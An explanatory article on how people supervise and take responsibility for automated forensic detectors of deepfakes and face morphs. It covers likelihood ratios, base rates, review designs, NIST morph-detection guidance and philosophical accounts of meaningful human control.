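# Human-in-the-loop and human-in-control in automated forensic detection

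## What a detector reports and what a forensic expert concludes

Automated forensic detection uses software, called a detector, to sort possible evidence into classes. A detector might classify a video as genuine or manipulated, two face images as the same person or different people, or a sound as a gunshot or some other noise. Much recent work concerns deepfakes, which are images, video or audio that someone has created or altered with artificial intelligence so that they misrepresent what happened. Platforms, police forces and courts can all use detectors, but they need different things from the output, and the person working with the detector has a different job in each.

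Suppose a forty-second video appears to show a building contractor handing an envelope of cash to a city official. Someone uploads it to a social platform, where a detector gives it a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the platform's threshold of 0.80, so the software flags the video as a likely deepfake. A moderator watches it and adds a warning label. Eight months later, a prosecutor offers the same file as evidence of bribery, and the official's lawyer argues that it is fake. The detector would presumably give the same score, but now someone has to explain to a court how strongly that score supports the lawyer's claim, and defend the explanation under cross-examination.

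The moderator is a human in the loop, a person who monitors a detector or reviews its outputs and can intervene. The expert who testifies is a human in control, a person who forms the forensic conclusion, can discount or reject the detector's output, and is responsible for that conclusion. A forensic conclusion is an expert's stated opinion on how strongly the findings support one account of the facts over another.

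### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most current deepfake detectors are neural networks that output a single number. Guo, Li and Tang (2026), in *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, describe the usual process for face images. The software crops the face, extracts features from it, condenses them and outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher values pointing towards a fake. Items that score above a chosen threshold are then classified as fake. A genuine item above the threshold is a false positive, and a fake below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors, because a very good fake can score lower than an odd but genuine photograph.

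A detector's score usually isn't a probability, though it looks like one. Guo and colleagues built their system on FaceForensics++, a standard research collection of manipulated face videos. Most genuine images in it scored between 0.40 and 0.45, and fakes clustered around 0.6. Reading 0.6 as "60% likely to be fake" would miss that this score is typical of fakes in that collection and rare among genuine images. After reviewing more than 400 studies, Van Lierop, Najdenkoska and colleagues (2026) raise the same difficulty in *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025*, asking what a 70% synthetic score is supposed to imply.

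Developers can calibrate a score, which means rescaling it on items of known status until the scores match observed frequencies. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) states that 90% of items with a calibrated score of 0.9 should be manipulated. Calibration helps, but the 90% holds only for the mix of fake and genuine items in the calibration set. Suppose half of that set was fake, and the detector then runs on a stream in which one item in a thousand is fake. The probability that an item with a calibrated score of 0.9 is fake falls to just under 1%, even if the detector works as well as before.

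Measured error rates vary considerably between detectors. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran three openly available detectors on 2,000 AI-generated images from the platform X and 2,000 ordinary photographs from Flickr. One detector caught 79.1% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the photographs. Another wrongly flagged a single photograph but caught only 7.5% of the AI images. Its scores did separate the two groups, but the dividing point was far below its threshold. At that threshold, a court could have inferred almost nothing from the detector not flagging an image.

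### What a flag is worth

Forensic scientists express the strength of an output as evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that output if one proposition is true divided by its probability if a rival proposition is true. A ratio above 1 supports the first proposition, a ratio below 1 supports the rival, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. The propositions are "this item is fake" and "this item is genuine", and the finding is the flag. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05, which is 19. To get from there to the probability that a flagged item is fake, one also needs the odds that held before anyone ran the detector (the prior odds). Bayes' rule connects them:

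odds after the flag = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 1 item in 1,000 is fake, the prior odds are 1 to 999. The flag raises them to 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. If the prior odds are even, the flag raises them to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

| Out of 100,000 items | 1 in 1,000 is fake | Half are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that the detector flags | 95 of 100 | 47,500 of 50,000 |
| Genuine items that it flags | 4,995 of 99,900 | 2,500 of 50,000 |
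| All flagged items | 5,090 | 50,000 |
| Probability that a flagged item is fake | about 1.9% | 95% |

For a platform like the one in the middle column, a 1.9% chance that a flagged video is fake is a good reason to look again. Its moderators can watch 5,090 videos instead of 100,000 and still see 95 of the 100 fakes. A moderator who opens a genuine video loses a minute or two. If the platform instead announced that every flagged video was fake, it would be wrong roughly 98 times in 100.

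The 95% in the right-hand column is no safer as a basis for testimony, because it assumes even prior odds and nothing in the detector supports that assumption. It also equals the share of fakes that the detector catches, which makes it easy to confuse that share with the share of flagged items that are fake. The same confusion can arise with published test results. For the detector with the 79.1% catch rate, Ali reports that 93.5% of the flagged images were AI-generated, but half of the images in that test were AI-generated to begin with. The flag has a likelihood ratio of about 14, so if one image in a thousand were fake, the 93.5% would fall to about 1.4%.

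### Why experts weigh two propositions

An expert who tells a court "this video is fake" has implicitly assumed some prior odds. In a trial, those odds depend on the rest of the evidence, which is for the judge or jury to weigh. In *State v. Amyda*, a sexual abuse case in Iowa, the complainant recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand in the video. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court found this enough to let the jury see the video, since the defence had pointed to deepfakes in general but to no sign of manipulation in this recording. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Council's guidance warns judges about both fakes passed off as genuine and genuine recordings attacked as fake, and likewise asks them to decide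 on the other evidence rather than on speculation.

Naming a class also requires deciding which error is worse, and the answer differs between a platform and a criminal court. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) separates the decision from the likelihood ratio, which the examiner (the specialist who applies forensic methods to the evidence) produces first.

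The second proposition also has a practical use, because it requires the expert to ask how often the same finding occurs in genuine material. If smeared mouths are as common in heavily compressed genuine videos as in deepfakes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a smeared mouth does not help to tell them apart. Van Lierop and colleagues note that many countries have adopted likelihood ratios as the standard for reporting this kind of evidence, yet every detection method in their review still outputs scores or class labels.

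Guo and colleagues did the conversion by estimating how scores are distributed among fakes and among genuine images, then dividing one density by the other at the observed score. They had hardly any data between the two peaks, so the division produced absurd ratios there, some in the billions. They therefore capped the ratios at about 98 to 1 in favour of "fake" and about 230 to 1 in favour of "genuine". On test images from the same collection, 6.9% of fakes and 9.2% of genuine images still received a ratio that favoured the wrong answer.

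Performance fell sharply on other collections. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine image, where 50% is guessing. By this measure, the underlying detector scored 98% on FaceForensics++, while the system scored between 62% and 78% on unfamiliar collections. Guo and colleagues call for more validation before anyone uses it in casework. That seems right, since a likelihood ratio from the wrong reference material can be more misleading than a raw score because it looks like a finished forensic result.

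### What the expert adds

In the bribery case, "fake or genuine" is probably too coarse a choice. The defence might say that someone swapped the official's face onto another man's body, or that software generated the whole scene. The prosecution might say that a phone recorded the meeting and a messaging app then compressed the file. The expert has to choose a pair of propositions that fits the dispute, and the choice affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose the 5% false positive rate came from clean files, and the detector flags 30% of genuine videos after this kind of compression while still catching 95% of fakes. The likelihood ratio of the flag then drops from 19 to about 3. The 30% is an invented figure, but the concern about compression is real. Van Lierop and colleagues found that only about a fifth of studies test how detectors cope with later processing, mainly JPEG compression and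 blurring, and that researchers often overlook ordinary steps such as taking a screenshot.

The expert also considers evidence unrelated to the score. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case, Judge Victoria Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had submitted fake video testimony. She noticed a flat, robotic delivery and, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, a mouth that did not match the words. She also examined the metadata, the technical information stored with a file. eDiscovery Today's *deepfake videos and images lead to terminating sanctions* (2025) quotes her reasoning that, according to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had captured one of the videos, but Apple's AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and needed a much newer phone. She ended the plaintiffs' case. A forensic examiner would look for the same kinds of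 evidence.

An examiner can multiply likelihood ratios only if the findings are independent of each other under each proposition, and two detectors with similar training may well make errors on the same items. Agreement between detectors can still be informative when someone has measured it. In Ali's test of three detectors, at least one flagged 95.7% of the AI images and 20.7% of the photographs, while at least two flagged 69.5% of the AI images and 1.7% of the photographs. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5 when at least one detector flags an image and roughly 40 when at least two do, but requiring two flags misses many more fakes.

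Context also matters when nobody disputes that a video is altered. A New Hampshire jury acquitted a man who had posted a deepfake of police footage from his own arrest, according to The Pulse of NH's *Man Acquitted In New Hampshire's First Deepfake Trial*. The dispute was over whether he meant to harm an officer or make a parody. *Process-Driven Modelling of Media Forensic Investigations* (Kraetzer, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI cannot tell a malicious deepfake from a harmless one and that a human expert must judge this from context. The claim about AI is easier to accept than the claim about experts. An expert can explain what an alteration does to a scene, but has no special insight into intent, which in New Hampshire was a matter for the jury.

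Examiners almost never know which generator made a questioned image, and the detectors that van Lierop and colleagues reviewed were 70% to 100% accurate on generators absent from their training data. The expert should therefore state what material the error rates come from and how closely the disputed file resembles it. In some cases, the expert should say that the score deserves no weight.

In court, the expert has to explain the method, and whatever might have influenced its result, to a judge or jury. This is hard when the method uses a neural network. *Media Forensics Considerations on DeepFake Detection with Hand-Crafted Features* (Siegel, Kraetzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that the features such a network learns rarely have a meaning that a person can interpret, so an expert cannot easily check whether a given decision is plausible. Heat maps can show which part of a face influenced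 the score, but not why that part mattered.

### Why forensic work uses process models

A court has little reason to trust an expert's judgement if no one else can retrace it. Forensic institutions address this partly through process models, which describe an investigation as phases, processing steps, data and roles. For the bribery video, the model would cover how the laboratory received and stored the file, which software version extracted the frames, what threshold applied, who interpreted the score and what they did with it.

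Kraetzer and colleagues argue that such models make investigations comparable, reproducible and open to certification. Fingerprint examiners have long had one, known as ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation, verification), but media forensics is a younger field and has no model as settled. If the steps are recorded, a second laboratory can repeat them and should get the same score. If the two experts still disagree, it is about interpretation, and a court can hear their arguments. Repeating the steps cannot show that the score was right, because a faulty detector will give the contractor's video 0.91 every time.

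To draw a conclusion from detector results, a forensic expert needs error rates for the whole chain of steps rather than for any single detector in it. Kraetzer and colleagues added two detectors to a working combination of three deepfake detectors. Each new detector was clearly better than guessing on its own, but average performance fell slightly. They had not expected this, and found out only because they tested the full combination before relying on it.

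Writing the process down also lets outsiders criticise it. Before admitting expert testimony, American courts may ask whether the method behind it has a known error rate, published standards and a record of peer review. In 2022 Kraetzer and colleagues judged that only a few very specific methods in media forensics met such criteria well enough.

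## Human in the loop: supervising a detector

The moderator who watched the contractor's video was "in the loop", a phrase from control engineering, where a loop is a circuit of measurement and correction. A thermostat closes a loop when it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. A pilot who reads an instrument and moves the stick is also part of a loop, because nothing else corrects the aircraft's course. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the history of the field from 1940 to 1985 into three equal periods. Engineers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the whole closed loop with the person inside it, and finally added computers to support the person's decisions or carry them out.

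Once a computer could run part of the loop, engineers had to decide what the person would still do. In the late 1970s, an experimental undersea arm at MIT could take a nut off a bolt by repeating a short program: grip the nut, turn it, pull, and measure the resistance. If the resistance exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. The person only watched, but could take over by pulling on a control stick or pressing a stop button.

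### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked such arrangements on a ten-level scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later reworded the levels, which run roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
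3. The computer narrows them down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then reports what it did.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it.
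10. The computer acts without involving the person at all.

Levels 5 and 6 look alike, but at level 5 the action goes ahead only if the person agrees, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. A reviewer who falls behind therefore delays the work at level 5, but at level 6 approves it by default without having looked at it.

A single scale is too crude for most systems, because a computer may do one part of a task alone and leave another to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguished four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the contractor's video, the platform's software acquired the information by fetching the file and cropping the faces. It analysed them by computing a score, which it compared with the threshold to select a flag. The moderator then decided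 on the warning label and attached it.

This moderator formally makes the final decision on every label, but the software has already selected which videos they will see. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Here, the moderator's job has changed from looking for fakes to checking the videos that the software flags.

### What the Expert Group meant by "in the loop"

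The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts who advised the European Commission, brought the engineers' vocabulary into European AI policy. Its 2019 ethics guidelines name three forms of oversight. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* quotes the definition of human in the loop: "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.

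Human on the loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Once a detector is in use, a person on the loop monitors it and steps in only when needed. Human in command is broader. As the law firm Pinsent Masons summarises it, someone can oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it in a given situation. That person can also decide against using it, set how much discretion its users have, or make sure that someone can override a decision.

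For a detector, a decision cycle is presumably the classification of one item. The Expert Group's definition of "in the loop" therefore requires that a person be able to intervene in every classification, whether or not the detector flags the item. It doesn't require that anyone actually intervene.

Everyday use is much looser. Pinsent Masons renders the same definition as human intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle. This is a different requirement, because a company could involve people in designing, testing and updating a detector without anyone looking at an individual result. In its guidance on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) mentions human judgement during design, in live monitoring and in audits after the decision, and warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes. In research on deepfake detection, *Media Forensic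 Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats both "in the loop" and "in command" as decision support, in which the person remains in control of the system, and so merges roles that the Expert Group kept apart.

The phrase "human in the loop" can also hide how many people are involved. Brandner and Louban (2024), in *Human(s) in the loop(s)*, take it from data science, where it describes a system that needs a human decision to complete a process. Drawing on interviews with German police investigators, data analysts and image specialists, they found so many people who fitted this description that they wrote of "humans in the loops". An investigator may consult several analysts repeatedly before getting a usable result, and a translator may have to check how the software interpreted slang or coded language. Investigators often don't know how the software works, and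 analysts may not know enough about the case to judge what a result means for it. A police force can truthfully say that a human is in the loop even if none of these people is well placed to notice an error.

### Four ways to supervise a detector

It is more informative to ask what the person sees, what they can change, and what happens if they do nothing. The answers differ considerably across four common designs.

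| Design | What the person sees | What the person can change | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Every item, with the class that the detector proposes | Any classification, before it takes effect | The item waits |
| Review of flagged items | Only items that score above the threshold | Any flag, but no pass | The flag waits or takes effect, depending on the default; unflagged items go through |
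| Referral of uncertain scores | Only items in a middle band of scores | The classification of those items | Referred items wait or receive a default class; the software handles all others |
| Monitoring with a stop function | Running totals, alarms and perhaps a sample | Whether the detector keeps running, and sometimes its threshold | The detector keeps running and its outputs take effect |

Only approval of every output clearly meets the Expert Group's definition of human in the loop, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. In the earlier example, a detector with a 95% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate screens 100,000 items, 100 of them fake. At 30 seconds an item, reviewers need about 833 hours, or roughly 21 forty-hour weeks, and they spend almost all of that time on genuine material. They do see the five fakes that the detector missed, but with the proposed class "genuine" beside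 them, which may sway their judgment.

Showing reviewers only the flagged items removes most of this work. They receive 5,090 items, 95 of them fake, and finish in about 42 hours. They never see the other 94,910 items, which include 5 fakes, so they can correct the detector's false positives but not its misses. Reviewers who made no mistakes would clear all 4,995 genuine items and confirm all 95 fakes. This would eliminate false positives, but the system would still catch only 95 of the 100 fakes, the same number as the detector alone. Any fake that reviewers mistakenly cleared would lower that number.

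Spot checks on the unflagged items are of limited help. If a reviewer draws 1,000 of them at random, the chance that the sample contains any of the five fakes is about 5%. The reviewer should therefore expect to find no fakes whether the detector missed five or none.

The system's default when no moderator reviews a flag also matters. On the platform in the bribery example, the moderator adds the label, so a flag that nobody opens has no effect and a fake keeps circulating. If the software instead attached the label and left the moderator to remove it, and the moderators stopped work for a week, 4,995 genuine videos would carry a deepfake warning. A company's policy could describe both arrangements as "human review of flagged content".

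Referring uncertain scores to a person requires two thresholds. The software acts alone on scores above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and sends those in between to a reviewer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 fakes and 500 genuine items score above the upper threshold, while 3 fakes and 90,400 genuine items score below the lower one. Reviewers get the remaining 17 fakes and 9,000 genuine items, and need about 75 hours to check them. This scheme misses three fakes instead of five, but the software now labels 580 items as fake without human review, and only 80 of these, about one in seven, are fake.

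The design also relies on errors receiving mid-range scores, but some do not. A convincing fake from an unfamiliar generator may score like an ordinary photograph and so never reach a reviewer.

A person who monitors a running detector and can stop it is "on the loop". Such jobs predate AI policy. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes how automation had created more and more jobs that gave people great responsibility and very little to do.

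What the monitor can notice depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a messaging app changes its compression and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 30%. The number of flags per 100,000 items jumps from 5,090 to 30,065, which anyone watching the total would notice. Suppose instead that a new generator appears and the detector misses 50 fakes instead of 5. The total falls only from 5,090 to 5,045. Chance alone would often produce larger differences between batches, since the standard deviation is about 70. A monitor with a stop button can therefore halt a surge of false alarms, but is unlikely to notice from the totals that more fakes are getting through. Stopping the detector also forces the platform to either publish everything unchecked or hold everything back.

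### Face morphs and the size of the review team

Passport offices and border agencies face these choices with morphs, which are photographs that blend two or more faces into one. If a passport contains a morph of two people, both may be able to travel on it, because the picture looks enough like each of them to pass a check by a border guard or a face recognition system. The risk is greatest where applicants supply their own photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises agencies on using morph detectors.

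Software for detecting morphed photographs comes in two kinds. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph and looks for traces of blending. It can work well on morphs made with software that its developers included in training, but it is often very inaccurate on unfamiliar types. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with one that the agency trusts, such as a picture taken live at a border gate. Its accuracy is more consistent across morphing methods because it usually builds on face recognition and relies less on traces in the image.

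Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport agency might choose a threshold that keeps daily false detections within what its reviewers can investigate. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications a day, nearly all of them genuine, and its team can investigate 50. The threshold then has to keep the false positive rate at or below about 0.5%. If staff cuts reduce the team's capacity to 30, the limit falls to 0.3% and the agency has to raise the threshold. More morphs are then likely to pass, so the size of the review team affects the detector's miss rate even if the reviewers' decisions don't change. Where the danger of fraud is higher, Ngan and Grother advise considering a lower threshold, which requires more investigators.

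At automated border gates, the people in command make further trade-offs. A morph detector adds its own false alarms to those of the face recognition system, so more legitimate travellers may be turned away. The agency might compensate by making face recognition slightly less strict, accepting that more impostors could get through. It might also skip morph detection for passports from countries that take every photograph under supervision. Both decisions affect which travellers the officer at the gate sees, though the officer has no part in making them.

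### Following a flagged photograph

Suppose a woman renews her passport online with a photograph that blends her face with a friend's, and a single-image detector flags it. Ngan and Grother set out the steps an officer might take. The officer first inspects the picture for irregularities around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and for uneven skin texture or colour. Touching up, printing and rescanning a morph can remove these signs. The officer then checks the metadata for a date or location that contradicts the application, or for the name of a morphing program, although a careful forger would have edited the metadata.

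Next, the officer retrieves the earlier photographs held under the woman's name and compares each with the new one, using a differential detector and face recognition. The officer can also search the whole database for the new photograph. An ordinary renewal photograph should return the applicant's own earlier pictures with very high similarity scores, while a morph should return them with scores that are still high but noticeably lower. If the friend has also applied for a passport before, her photographs may appear among the results, which would give the officer a lead that the original flag could not.

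In Ngan and Grother's list, the officer then rejects the application, keeps the documents as evidence of possible fraud and requests a new trusted photograph, taken live at a supervised site if possible. They expect some investigations to find that a flagged photograph is legitimate, but the list has no separate step for clearing one. This may matter less than it seems, because an honest applicant can have another picture taken, though that can be inconvenient for someone who lives far from an office. The officer can protect the passport without establishing that the first photograph was a morph, although a fraud prosecution would need evidence that it was.

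Suppose instead that the single-image detector misses the morph and the agency issues the passport. The friend presents it at a border gate, where a differential detector compares the passport photograph with a picture from the gate's camera and flags the pair. An officer takes her to secondary inspection, if possible, and compares her with the photograph, looking at scars, moles and the shape of her ears. None of these features is conclusive. She may have got a scar after the photograph was taken, or covered a mole with make-up.

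The officer then takes a new, high-quality picture of her and runs the differential detector again on the passport photograph and the new picture. A score below the threshold may mean the gate gave a false alarm. The officer also recomputes the score for the original pair, in case the two installations run different versions of the software.

Face recognition provides another check. Call the passport photograph M, the gate picture X and the new picture Y. For an honest traveller, Ngan and Grother expect the similarity scores to rise in this order:

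M with X < M with Y < X with Y

The last pair should match best because both pictures show the same person on the same day. If M and Y score far below the usual range for two pictures of one person, and the passport is much less than ten years old, the passport photograph may be a morph. A middle score from a deepfake detector in the referral design means that the software cannot separate the classes well, but in face recognition a middle score can itself suggest a morph, since a morph resembles each contributor less than a true portrait would. Ageing, surgery, injury and poor image quality also lower the score. The officer therefore needs to know which scores this software gives for ordinary travellers, preferably from the agency's own experience.

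In both investigations, much of the benefit comes from evidence that the detector did not have. The passport officer consults old photographs, and the border officer takes a new one. If the passport also stores fingerprints or iris images, the border officer can check those. A forger is less likely to have manipulated them because agencies often collect them in person. An officer who only looked at the same picture for another 30 seconds would have far less evidence, particularly as a good morph may show no visible faults.

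These steps begin only after a flag or another reason for suspicion. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan told a workshop in 2026 that one of the leading differential detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine case in a hundred. Nobody knows how common morphs are. If one traveller in 10,000 had a morph in their passport, officers would inspect about 1,007 of every 100,000 travellers. About 7 of those inspected would have morphs, and the detector would miss about 3 others.

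Ngan suggested that agencies could first run such detectors "behind the scenes" and investigate the flags afterwards. An agency could then learn how many of its flags were false without delaying travellers. It would still not learn how many morphs it had missed, because investigators would again see only the flagged cases. To measure misses, an agency has to test the detector on photographs it already knows are morphs. NIST does this in its benchmark, and withholds some of the images from developers so that they cannot train on them.

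## Human in control: deciding the forensic conclusion

A forensic expert in a fraud trial has to defend a conclusion about a suspected morph, whereas a passport officer can reject the image without proving that it is one. In *Human-in-control and quality assurance aspects for a benchmarking framework*, Krätzer, Siegel and colleagues describe human control as a long-established, strict requirement in forensics, which other fields have begun to adopt because of AI regulation. However, a laboratory can easily claim to meet the requirement, because almost any workflow leaves some decision to a person.

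A person is in control of a forensic conclusion if they meet five conditions:

1. They choose the propositions that the conclusion compares.
2. They understand what the detector's output can and cannot show about those propositions.
3. They can give the output as much weight as they think it deserves, including none.
4. They have the authority to reach a conclusion that differs from the output, or to reach none.
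5. They have to explain the conclusion to people who can challenge it.

This working definition combines philosophical work on control, research on human oversight and the ordinary requirements for expert testimony. It is not a published standard or a legal test.

What the parties dispute limits the choice of propositions, and that choice determines whether the detector is relevant. If the defence in the bribery case alleges a face swap, but the developers trained the detector only on fully generated scenes, its score of 0.91 may have little bearing on the dispute.

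Weighing a detector's output and departing from it are separate powers, and a laboratory can grant an examiner either one alone. If the laboratory's software merges the detector's score with findings about metadata and lighting before she sees anything, she can write any conclusion she likes but can't remove the detector's contribution from the merged number. If she instead sees each finding separately, but the report form offers only "genuine" and "manipulated", she can discard a score she judges worthless but can't report that the evidence is inconclusive.

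The duty to explain draws on the Expert Group's later assessment list. As *Media Forensic Considerations of the Usage of Artificial Intelligence* quotes it, accountability includes being able to explain one's aims, motivations and reasons. An examiner who expects to be asked why she trusted a score from a heavily compressed file has good reason to check beforehand whether the score is trustworthy.

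### Tracking and tracing

Much of the philosophical groundwork for human control comes from a debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Campaigners and several governments demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but had no detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out to provide one, and argues that being in the loop is not enough. A person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on helps to cause the result, but lacks the information and options to direct it.

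Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the work of the free will philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person may see a strong reason to go into the street and help someone, but be unable to do it. The phobia excuses them because it makes the process unresponsive to reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has no such excuse, because they knowingly relied on chance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. An expert who knowingly copies a detector's classification into her report is then in much the same position as the person who tossed the coin, and can't blame the software.

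Their "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. They make this more precise with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For a deepfake detector, the test comes down to two statements:

- If the video were genuine, the detector would not flag it.
- If the video were fake, the detector would flag it.

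Some errors are acceptable if the system is reliable enough for its purpose, but that reliability must hold across varied circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that separated pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies, apparently without error. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A deepfake detector might similarly rely on the compression typical of the fakes in its training data. Its false positive rate could then be low in tests but high for genuine videos compressed by a messaging app.

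The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets the condition, because no single person meets both requirements. The forensic equivalent would be a software company whose engineers know that their detector fails on compressed video but never testify, and an expert who testifies after reading only the sales brochure.

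Control does not guarantee a good result. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be in full control of it, which is why the commander is culpable. An expert can likewise meet all five conditions and still be wrong or dishonest.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) later refined the tracking condition by dividing it into world-tracking, which means representing the relevant facts accurately enough, and reason-tracking, which means responding to the purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible. A detector could achieve world-tracking without reason-tracking. For example, if the phone that recorded the bribery video had automatically smoothed everyone's skin, a flag for manipulation would be accurate but irrelevant to whether the official took the envelope, which is what the court wants to know.

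*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system may respond perfectly to someone's immediate reasons while missing the more distant ones behind them. It also reports an argument that meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just the ones they do act on. This matters in forensics because one side often pays the expert. If an examiner adjusted a detector until it supported her client, the detector would follow her wishes closely but, on this view, would not be under meaningful human control.

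### What the person needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if they have four things:

- **Causal power:** they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
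- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including which action would help.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do what the role requires.

On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or decisions that the workplace ignores by default.

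Causal power corresponds to being able to discard the output and reach a different conclusion, and epistemic access corresponds to understanding what the output can show. Self-control and fitting intentions have no direct counterpart among the five conditions, which describe a role rather than the state of the person in it. An exhausted or partisan expert may have every power the role requires and still use it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot prevent bad intentions, but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

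The four requirements, however, do not include choosing propositions. An overseer who distrusts a detector can fulfil the role by switching it off, but an expert who does so must still give the court an answer, even if it is that the evidence supports neither side.

Sterz and colleagues also warn that if overseers have to file a report explaining each override of a system, they may accept outputs they know they should reject. A laboratory can avoid this by requiring the same explanation when examiners agree with the detector.

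There is some evidence that having a real choice affects how overseers see their own role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These findings are about perceptions, so they don't establish that a real choice makes people better at preventing crashes.

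### More automation without less control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) proposes separate scales for automation and human control, so that a system can be high on both. For example, a phone camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user previews the picture, chooses the framing and can tap the screen to correct the focus. Shneiderman rejects the one-dimensional thinking behind Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, on which each step up gives the computer more to do and the person less.

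The same two scales apply to an examination of the bribery video:

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | An examiner ticks visual signs on a checklist, and a fixed rule turns the total into a conclusion | An examiner studies the frames by eye and forms an opinion |
| **High automation** | Software scores the video and writes the conclusion | Software scores the video and retrieves test results for similar files, and an examiner decides what the score is worth |

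The checklist shows that doing the work by hand does not put someone in control. The examiner shown in the bottom right corner does less manual work than the one who studies every frame, but may understand the evidence better.

Shneiderman also warns against too much human control, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) likewise treats it as a separate failure from too much automation. Jet pilots, for example, cannot engage the reverse thrusters until a landing-gear sensor registers that the plane is on the ground. An examiner who can change the cropping or the choice of frames after seeing the score might keep adjusting them until she gets a score she likes, perhaps without realising it. The laboratory could have her fix these settings before she sees any score, which would still leave her free to reach her own conclusion.

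Shneiderman's examples show that high automation and high control can go together, but not that they usually do. He calls for objective measures of both, and without them a vendor can easily claim that its product is high on both scales. His framework also leaves open whose control counts. In his preferred design for a hospital pain pump, the patient, the doctors and the control centre each control something different. The patient squeezes a trigger for more medicine, machine learning helps to choose the dose, and the control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

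### Five hard cases

The definition is most useful where someone clearly has a part in the result but may not control the conclusion.

| | Chooses the propositions | Understands the output | Can weigh or discard it | Can conclude otherwise or not at all | Must explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer with 20 seconds for each flag** | No | Perhaps, from training | Barely | Can reject a flag, but not leave it open | No |
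| **Examiner who never runs the detector** | Yes | Yes, given the test results and processing record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Manager who sets the threshold** | No | Perhaps | Only for all items at once | No | Only the threshold |
| **Expert who cannot interpret the model** | Yes | Yes, if tests covered similar material | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not why the model gave this score |
| **Examiner who sees only what a filter selects** | Yes, for the selected items | Yes, for the selected items | Yes, for the selected items | Yes, for the selected items | Yes, but cannot account for the rest |

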